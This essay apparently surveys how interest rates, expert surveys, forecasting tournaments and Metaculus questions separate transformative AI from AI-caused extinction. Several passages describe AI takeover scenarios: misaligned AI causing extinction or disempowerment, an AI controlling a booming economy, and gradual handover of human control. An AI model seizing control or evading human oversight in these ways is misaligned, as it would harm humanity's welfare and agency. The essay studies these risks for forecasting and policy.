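The first two cases come from a post by Chow and colleagues, who note that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. The third applies the same formula to extinction. The simple sum is less accurate at high rates, and the exact formula gives 14.5% for the third case.

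Interest rates would not clearly distinguish explosive growth from extinction, because investors would not know which to expect and either prospect would raise rates. Suppose a ten-year bond would normally pay 3% a year. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone before the bond repays would raise its rate to about 4.1%, and a 10% chance that consumption grows by 30% a year throughout would raise it to about 4.0%. Investors would demand more in both cases because the repayment would matter little to people who had become nearly 14 times richer, and no one would be alive to receive it after extinction.

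An inclusive definition therefore suits the model. Someone who saw the rate rise could conclude that investors thought transformative AI more likely, but could not tell whether they were hopeful or afraid. With a growth-based definition, that person would have to work out how much of the rise came from fear of extinction, which the rate alone does not show. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) also uses an inclusive definition, under which transformative AI has large and lasting effects on living standards, "particularly through impacts on consumption or existential risk".

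However, the definition cannot include every existential catastrophe. The prospect of a disaster with survivors lowers interest rates rather than raising them, because people save to have something to live on afterwards. In the same model, a 10% chance that AI halves everyone's consumption next year would lower the one-year rate from 3% to about −7%, if borrowers could still repay. An AI takeover that left people alive but poor would therefore tend to lower rates. Chow and colleagues make a similar distinction between extinction and the "rare disasters" that economists more often study.

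### Evidence from bonds

Long-term real rates were low when the post came out. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. Anyone who believed investors were wrong could borrow cheaply, perhaps to pay for work on AI safety, or bet that rates would rise.

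Low rates are much better evidence against a high probability of extinction than against a modest one. On the formula above, a 50% chance of extinction in the next 30 years would add more than two percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 10% chance would add only about a third of a point, which would be easy to miss among everything else that affects bonds.

The argument also needs evidence that real interest rates respond to expected growth. To test this, Chow and colleagues used ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation by professional forecasters in 89 countries. They estimate that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, with an average estimate of 0.53. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

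These results support the direction of the effect but give little evidence of its size in the case of AI. Changes in expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. To reduce noise, Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although most of the results held when those observations were included. A jump from 2% to 30% would be 56 times that limit. Taken at face value, their average estimate implies a rate of about 17% in the aligned case, not 31%.

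Their evidence on extinction is more indirect. A study in Malawi found that people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. Another found that people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In both studies, people were responding to the prospect of their own deaths and could still leave their savings to others. In the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues said they had found essentially no research on how extinction risk itself affects interest rates.

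According to Andrews and Farboodi, the latest version of the paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (June 2026), reaches the same main conclusion and again finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. It also discusses exceptions, such as the possibility that AI might make the future so uncertain that people save more as a precaution, which would lower rates.

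### Stocks, land and other clues

Chow and colleagues considered stock prices a poor guide to whether investors expect a boom or extinction, even though a boom could raise profits and extinction would make every company worthless. The company that develops transformative AI might not be publicly traded, might have promised to give away its largest profits, or might lose them to a government that takes it over.

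Faster growth could even make stocks fall. Investors value future profits less when interest rates are high, and if *θ* is above 1, rates rise by more than growth does. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgages that implies a *θ* of about 10. At that value, news of faster growth would make stocks fall sharply. So although a rise in stock prices could be a sign that investors expect aligned AI, a fall would not show that they fear extinction.

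The price of land and raw materials might soar if AI could replace workers but not these inputs. But higher interest rates and fear of extinction would also lower these prices, so Chow and colleagues did not think the prices would settle the matter either.

Andrews and Farboodi developed a more precise test, comparing ordinary US government bonds with inflation-linked ones that repay on the same date. Both would be worthless after human extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change around the release of new AI models, at least for long-term bonds, so beliefs about extinction could not be the only cause of the price changes. But the test cannot distinguish extinction from extreme abundance. If everyone could have whatever they wanted, money would also be worthless, and the ratio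 would again stay the same.

### Objections and recent evidence

The formula already assumes that people care about savings only if they survive. As survival becomes less likely, saving becomes somewhat less attractive than spending now, so interest rates can rise without a spending spree. This is a reasonable reply, in theory, to the many people who doubt that anyone would spend their savings because the world might end, since someone who thought doom was likely might still plan for the futures in which they survive. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also concludes from a model that people become more impatient when they face extinction, and adds that this weakens the incentive to prevent it. However, this reasoning does not show that real investors behave this way.

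Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. That makes sense if growth means more of the same goods. But if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, such as treatments for aging, an extra dollar might remain valuable however rich people become.

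Chow and colleagues accept that aligned AI would then leave rates unchanged, while the risk of extinction would still raise them. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. In either case, rates would be more useful for telling the two outcomes apart, because any rise caused by AI would have to come from fear of extinction.

Growth might also benefit only some people. Chow and colleagues replied in their post that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so rates would rise if a rich minority expected to become much richer. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

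Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later counterexample by the economist Caleb Maresca, a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, while the people whose savings determine the price of safe bonds may not share in the gains. Growth of 11% is well below the 30% threshold, but the model shows that rapid growth need not raise rates.

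Investors may also have paid too little attention to AI. Chow and colleagues thought this would be surprising, because they estimated that investors who corrected the mistake could make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. Andrews and Farboodi have since found signs that bond investors notice AI. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Bond yields, the returns investors earn by holding bonds, moved more around these dates than chance would explain.

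But yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In a simple model like that of Chow and colleagues, these falls would mean that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for faster progress in AI to do either.

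Andrews and Farboodi discuss explanations besides Maresca's. AI might enrich people who save a large share of their income, or faster growth might make US government debt safer. Their data don't show which explanation is right. Still, if good news about AI lowers yields, low rates are weak evidence that investors have dismissed transformative AI.

By late 2026, long-term real rates had shown no sign of rising towards the 13% or 31% in the example. In a March interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why expectations of growth had not yet affected them.

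Corporate investment suggests more optimism about growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. They argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Investment may be better than interest rates for telling which outcome people expect, since expecting extinction gives a company no reason to build more data centers.

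### Jones's trade-off

A government deciding whether to allow advanced AI has to weigh the benefits of growth against the risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much of that risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year that it kills everyone. People can stop at any time, after which they are safe and keep their wealth but grow no richer. At the start, they value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Using AI for longer is worthwhile as long as:

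growth > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life, in years of consumption

At first the gain from growth is 10% and the expected loss from extinction is 6%, so they go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If *θ* is 1, this takes 40 years. By then they are about 55 times richer, but they have run a 33% risk of extinction. If *θ* is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%.

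Growiec and Prettner quote Jones's explanation that "life becomes increasingly valuable" as consumption brings less and less benefit. Jones also considered AI that cures diseases. This makes the risk more worth taking, because the technology that might kill people could also extend their lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones turned from whether to develop AI to the cost of making it safer.

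A forecast that counts extinction as transformative AI would be of little use for either question. A 40% chance of transformative AI could be a strong reason to go ahead or to stop, depending on how much of the 40% is extinction.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

In 2024, Growiec described a filter beyond which civilization can only speed up or vanish. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI by what it can do, and the April 2026 version of their paper allows for more outcomes than these two.

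Four probabilities determine the outcome: that transformative AI arrives (*p*<sub>1</sub>), that it then takes over (*p*<sub>2</sub>), that its goals are misaligned from the start (*p*<sub>3</sub>), and that an initially aligned system cannot correct its goals when circumstances change (*p*<sub>4</sub>).

| What happens | Formula | If each probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI does not arrive, and growth continues much as before | 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> | 50% |
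| It arrives but does not take over, and growth is faster without exploding | *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) | 25% |
| It takes over and stays aligned, bringing abundance | *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>4</sub>) | 6.25% |
| It takes over with misaligned goals, causing extinction or permanent disempowerment | *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> | 12.5% |
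| It takes over with good goals but later causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub> | 6.25% |

The last two rows give a total risk of about 19%. Another of their illustrations, in which transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, gives about 20%. Two forecasters could therefore nearly agree on the total risk even if one thought transformative AI was twice as likely as the other did.

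Growiec and Prettner use "takeover" broadly, to include people choosing to hand over decisions because AI makes them faster and more cheaply. They assume that a growth explosion requires takeover in this sense, since slow human decisions would hold up everything else. This assumption matters because it means people cannot have explosive growth without the danger. If people could stay in charge of an economy growing by 30% a year, they would not face the same choice between growth and safety.

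A takeover could go wrong in several ways. The AI might not care about people at all. It might pursue human welfare but leave out something essential, such as fresh water, or include something lethal, such as an addictive drug. Rapid growth might have side effects that gradually become deadly. Or the AI might stop working after people had become unable to live without it.

To compare these futures, Growiec and Prettner add up the value of human consumption over time. They give less weight to later years and to years that people may not live to see. Extinction scores zero from then on, however much the machines go on producing. In their main case, impatience is 3% a year, and a takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The table shows what someone deciding on humanity's behalf would accept:

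| *θ* | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 (preferred value) | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The acceptable risk falls so steeply because, when *θ* is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. People close to that limit gain little from becoming richer but lose almost everything if they die.

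How close they are depends on the ratio of today's consumption to subsistence, the level at which Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero. Their results imply a ratio of about 47,000, which looks more like a sum in dollars than a plausible multiple of subsistence. With a ratio of 100, the same formulas give a highest acceptable risk of about 6% and an earliest date of about 93 years. A 6% limit is still below the 10–25% risk that some heads of AI companies have mentioned, but it is much less strict than 0.28%.

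Growiec and Prettner also calculated how much removing the danger would be worth. Even if *θ* is only 1, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year from then on. By comparison, they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. It is hard to disagree that this was too little. But the 87.5% is the value of eliminating the risk, and spending that much might not eliminate it.

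Their scenarios leave out extinction caused by less capable AI. They assume that AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI does not arrive, so their table of outcomes omits a virus that someone designed with a narrow AI tool. They acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would make the total risk higher than in their analysis. The interest-rate argument does cover such a virus, because investors who feared it would have less reason to save whether or not the tool was called transformative.

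## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Economists who model the danger from AI need the probability that transformative AI arrives and the probability that it then ends badly. They usually take both from surveys and forecasting tournaments, whose organizers tend to ask separately when AI will be able to do some range of work and how the future will turn out if it can. Respondents therefore do not have to decide whether causing human extinction would itself make an AI transformative. Their answers are still easy to misread, because each organizer defines arrival and disaster differently.

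### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the results of that round as "coming soon", but they had not appeared by March 2026.

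Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, defined as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assume it will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

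In 2023, as in 2022, the median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% chance. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Asking when machine intelligence will arrive separately from how bad its effects will be lets readers see which belief has changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, while their median probability of extremely bad outcomes did not change. A single forecast that counted extinction as transformative AI would have combined the two beliefs.

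The 5% is the chance of any extremely bad outcome, which includes extinction but might also include a permanent dictatorship. It also has no deadline, so multiplying it by the 50% chance of machine intelligence by 2047 does not give a 2.5% chance of extinction by 2047. The bad outcome could come centuries later. Respondents assume that machine intelligence will exist, so their answers don't cover futures in which a weaker system kills everyone before anyone builds machine intelligence.

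AI Impacts also asked about extinction without that assumption. One version of the question was about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. This version covers extinction by a virus designed with a narrow AI tool, but it also covers outcomes in which people survive without any power, so it is broader than extinction.

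Another version of the question asked about the same outcomes, but only if they came from people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. Losing control is just one way AI could cause extinction, so a consistent group could not think it more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

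Wording had an even larger effect on the forecasts of arrival. When asked about whole occupations instead of tasks, the researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for machine intelligence. Yet machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. For predicting when transformative AI will arrive, this gap probably matters more than whether to add a few percentage points for extinction.

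The results also depend on who is asked. The organizers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a version of the question about future AI advances. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median, though the audience had chosen to come and the wording was slightly different. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group, roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

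*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey that is sometimes quoted alongside these. Its respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, and put the chance that this would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. That is far above 5%, but it combines two categories that AI Impacts keeps separate.

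### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey respondent may spend only a few minutes on a question about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament that gave participants four months. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

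The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The median forecasts for disasters caused by AI by 2100 were:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Dividing the second row by the first gives the share of AI catastrophes that each group expected to end in extinction, which was about one in four for the experts and one in six for the superforecasters. Dividing medians is a rough method, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether it would end in extinction.

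The threshold of 5,000 makes extinction slightly easier to establish, because survivors might be able to confirm it. It is also extremely strict. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive and would not qualify. Some participants thought extinction unlikely because millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little reason to spend resources killing them. This is a sensible argument about extinction, but it is no reason to worry less about AI takeover, since an AI system could control the world and ignore those people. The institute probably chose these thresholds because they were easier to define than a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

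After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI and transformative AI. Its definition of AGI was almost the same as the Future Fund's, with the phrase about a comparably profound transformation but without the clause on extinction. It defined transformative AI by economic growth, requiring world output in some year to exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. The table compares the median answers, which Hadshar reports, with answers to a tournament question about when Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

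| What has to happen | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 21% | 45.5% |
| AGI, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI", meaning growth above 15% in a year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |
| Growth above 15% in a year, by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

Extinction can explain very little of the nine-percentage-point gap between the superforecasters' forecasts for AGI and transformative AI, because they gave AI extinction a probability of less than 1% by 2100. They thought 15% growth was much harder to reach than AGI. Extinction could still contribute slightly to the gap, since a participant might reasonably have counted it as a profound transformation, whereas a growth threshold excludes it unless the boom comes first. Whether extinction counts makes a large difference to a forecast only if the forecaster thinks extinction is fairly likely.

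The last two rows are inconsistent, because they describe the same event and it cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. The AI experts were even less consistent, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Apart from the deadline, the only difference between the questions is that the 2070 one used the words "transformative AI", so forecasters may have pictured something more likely than the definition they were given. If that happened among people who had spent months making forecasts, a definition in a footnote will not do much to control how readers understand the term.

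The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI arrived by 2070. (The first figure is lower than in the tournament because it comes from the later survey.) They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by then, so the futures in which it does contribute 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13 percentage points. The remaining 0.095 points, about two-fifths of the total, must come from futures without AGI by 2070, in which AGI might arrive later in the century or weaker AI might cause extinction. These medians come from different questions, so the fraction is not precise, but multiplying the chance of AGI by the risk if it arrives would leave out a good part of the total risk.

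There are reasons to doubt both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The superforecasters had mostly earned their reputations on political and economic questions due to resolve within two years. One participant, who seems to have been classed as a superforecaster by mistake, complained that the discussion was barely better than ordinary internet discussion.

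People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which they answer. In a separate survey of the public, the median chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds with different examples to guide them. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, guessed that the format would sway experts and superforecasters less, but agreed that researchers had barely studied forecasts of such unlikely events. According to the announcement, few tournament participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other.

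### A takeover with a booming economy

The institute then ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.12%.

Existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse required world output to stay below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its level at the time, or the population to stay below 1 million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years.

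Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that this covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophe he expected. AI might permanently take over the world but leave many people alive, with a booming economy under its control. Output and population would both be far above the thresholds. A forecaster who shared his view and gave a 40% chance of catastrophe in his sense would have to answer 10%, and readers might mistake this for much greater optimism about AI.

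The organizers replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which also counts an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They interviewed experts but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for either. Their advisers from the concerned side had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough, and the forecasts seemed to the organizers to support this.

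Greenblatt has the stronger argument. Resolution criteria are useful when someone will settle the question, but nobody will check world output every year for a million years. The thresholds could only help participants picture the same thing, and a plain description of AI takeover might have done that just as well. Still, the organizers would have had to define "takeover" too, which is difficult, especially if people hand over control gradually and willingly.

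A broader definition would also have made the disagreement look smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe outcomes, including large falls in population or human well-being. Some of the skeptics' confidence was therefore about timing and about extinction and collapse in particular, and they were less sure that AI would turn out well.

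### Forecasts on Metaculus

Tournaments end, but people can keep updating their forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions and scores them for accuracy. One of its questions is about when transformative AI will arrive. In a copy the Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, the median answer of 169 forecasters was May 2040. An earlier reading of Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had a median of November 2039, with a 25% chance of arrival before mid-June 2030 and an 11.7% chance of arrival after 2100.

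On a related question, 114 forecasters gave a median of October 2059 for the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%. That is 19 years after the site's 2040 date for transformative AI. Different people answered the two questions, which might explain part of the gap. Still, quoting the 2040 date as a forecast of explosive growth contradicts what the site's forecasters expect.

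In autumn 2025, 142 Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance of yes to the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Forecasters also gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 (lbiii, 2024). If they expect AGI well before 2100, as their other answers suggest, the two figures together imply that most of the danger comes in the first few years after AGI. Another possible explanation is that forecasters enter 2% for any terrible and unlikely event.

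Another question is when the last person will die if AI causes human extinction before 2300. The median is February 2046, more than 13 years before the median date for growth of 30%. This is only weak support for Kokotajlo's view that catastrophe could come before growth, because AI probably advances unusually fast in futures where it kills everyone, and growth might come early in those futures too.

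### Why extinction distorts scores

Forecasters on Metaculus earn points when questions resolve, and bettors elsewhere earn money. If humans go extinct, neither reward will be worth anything, and no one who predicted it will be left to confront those who wrongly dismissed the danger. This affects forecasters' motivation and also changes which answer earns the best score.

Take the Brier score, a common rule in which a lower score is better. A forecaster believes that the probability of extinction is *p* and reports *q*. The score is (1 − *q*)² if everyone dies and *q*² if they do not, so the forecaster expects:

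*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the rule normally rewards honesty. But no one could score the forecast after an extinction, so the only part that matters to the forecaster is (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* is zero. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die gets the best score by reporting 0%. Bets have the same flaw, because a contract that pays out on human extinction is worthless to its owner whether or not extinction happens.

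The distortion reaches forecasts of transformative AI as well. In the earlier example of 100 futures, the chance of transformative AI was 40%, 36% or 30%, depending on the definition. Now suppose that forecasters receive their scores at the end, if anyone is alive. Only the 90 futures with survivors matter to them, and AI causes a boom in 30 of these. The best answer is therefore 33% under all three definitions. Careful wording about extinction would have no effect on forecasters who cared only about their scores. (The growth-based answer would be higher if scores came out between a boom and a later extinction.)

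It is unclear how much forecasters lower their extinction forecasts in practice to improve their scores. Points on Metaculus are worth little, and many people who forecast the chance of extinction do so because they want others to know the answer. Even a 2% forecast is well above the 0% that someone who cared only about their score would give.

The institute's solution in the tournament was reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for accurately estimating what other participants will predict. The organizers can check these estimates within weeks. There is some evidence that people who are good at this are also good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they are also good at forecasting decades ahead. The method also rewards knowing the consensus, which could be wrong.

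The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might mean that better forecasters are less worried, or that people with unusual opinions, including correct ones, tend to overestimate how many others share them.

Another approach is to judge forecasters by questions that resolve sooner. The institute plans to use results from 2024 and 2030 to see whose longer forecasts deserve more trust. One question asked for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The experts' median was $65 million and the superforecasters' was $35 million. The experts were closer, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had already cost around $60 million. But forecasts of slow progress tend to be proved wrong earlier than forecasts of fast progress, so an early result against the superforecasters was likely anyway.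 Also, the participants most and least worried about AI mostly agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators. Where the two groups expect the same outcomes by 2030, those outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100.

People can also bet on extinction by having the optimist pay in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The person who expects extinction can spend the money beforehand, and the optimist is repaid only if people survive. The weakness is that such a bet is also a loan, in this case at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, so Yudkowsky could have accepted the terms either because he feared AI or because he wanted to borrow $100.

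### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. The medians that assume neither scenario come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026. The table also includes the 2022 tournament for comparison.

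| Forecasters and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The scenarios separate AI's abilities from the harm it does, much as AI Impacts does, but the experts saw a strong connection between the two. They judged a catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists both said this was because society would have less time to adapt.

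Over four years of very fast progress in AI, the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, but their estimate for 2100 hardly changed. The experts' estimate for 2100 fell by more than half. That fall probably has more to do with who was on the panel than with AI, since the tournament had drawn many of its experts from effective altruism.

These figures count a catastrophe that kills 11% of humanity the same as one that kills everyone, so none of them is a forecast of extinction, and 5% is closer to an upper limit on the experts' estimate of sudden extinction by AI this century. If they expected one such catastrophe in four to end in extinction, as the AI experts of 2022 seemed to, their estimate would be a little over 1%. A slow extinction, in which fewer than 10% of people died in any five-year period, would not count.

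These numbers also exclude harm without mass death, but the institute asked about some of it separately. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. The experts consider this far more likely than mass death. If AI made such regimes permanent, the result could be an existential catastrophe that the question about deaths would not measure.

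For one question in the first wave of the LEAP panel, experts predicted how other panelists would later describe the state of AI. The report accompanying the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally presented their answers as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected it after readers pointed this out. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to find that AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario. This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because if every expert were certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", they would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

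A smaller poll can be misread in a similar way. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI's long-run effect on humanity. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 48.5% expected it to be fairly or very good and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. The 9.7% is the share of researchers who thought an extremely negative outcome was the most likely one, and the poll does not show how much probability the others gave it. In AI Impacts' survey, by contrast, a researcher who expected a good outcome could still record a 10% chance of extinction.

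The same poll shows that asking in two steps is becoming harder. About 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24% expected it within two years, and about 4% thought it impossible. The first group would take a question about what will happen if AGI arrives to be about the present, and would think that any five-year forecast period starting at its arrival had already begun.

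## Proposals for telling good transformations from bad

AI Impacts asks survey respondents to rate how good or bad the effects of AI will be on a five-step scale, without explaining what "good" means. Several writers about the future have tried to be more exact. None of them was defining transformative AI, but each had to decide how to separate the size of a change from how good or bad it is.

### Catastrophes that kill no one

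Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, began with a case that earlier definitions handled badly. A totalitarian regime takes control of the world, and humanity survives but has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, so it is unclear whether the takeover qualifies while escape remains possible. Excluding it seems wrong, since people should avoid it for the same reasons they should avoid extinction. But it would be strange to call the loss permanent if people later escaped and recovered.

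Their solution was to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by likelihood. They called the opposite an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event after which the future has much more expected value than before, and they called the chance of such an event existential hope. J. R. R. Tolkien had coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

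Greaves later made the definition more precise. The value in question is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, so extinction can serve as the zero point. She suggests 90% as a "large fraction", but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose that extinction scores 0, a flourishing future scores 100, and each is 50% likely. The expected value is 50. A government then uses AI to take over the world and watch everyone in it. It kills no one, but life under the regime is so poor that the future would score only 2 if the regime lasted forever. People have a 10% chance of escaping, which would restore the prospects they had before. Just after the takeover, the expected value is:

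0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8

| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 50 | 6.8 | Falls by 86% |
| People lose their last chance of escape | 6.8 | 2 | Falls by 71% |
| People escape instead | 6.8 | 50 | Rises more than sevenfold |

With a threshold of 50%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even though nobody has died, and losing the last chance of escape is a second one. If people do escape, the takeover was still a catastrophe, followed by a eucatastrophe. With a threshold of 90%, neither loss would count as an existential catastrophe.

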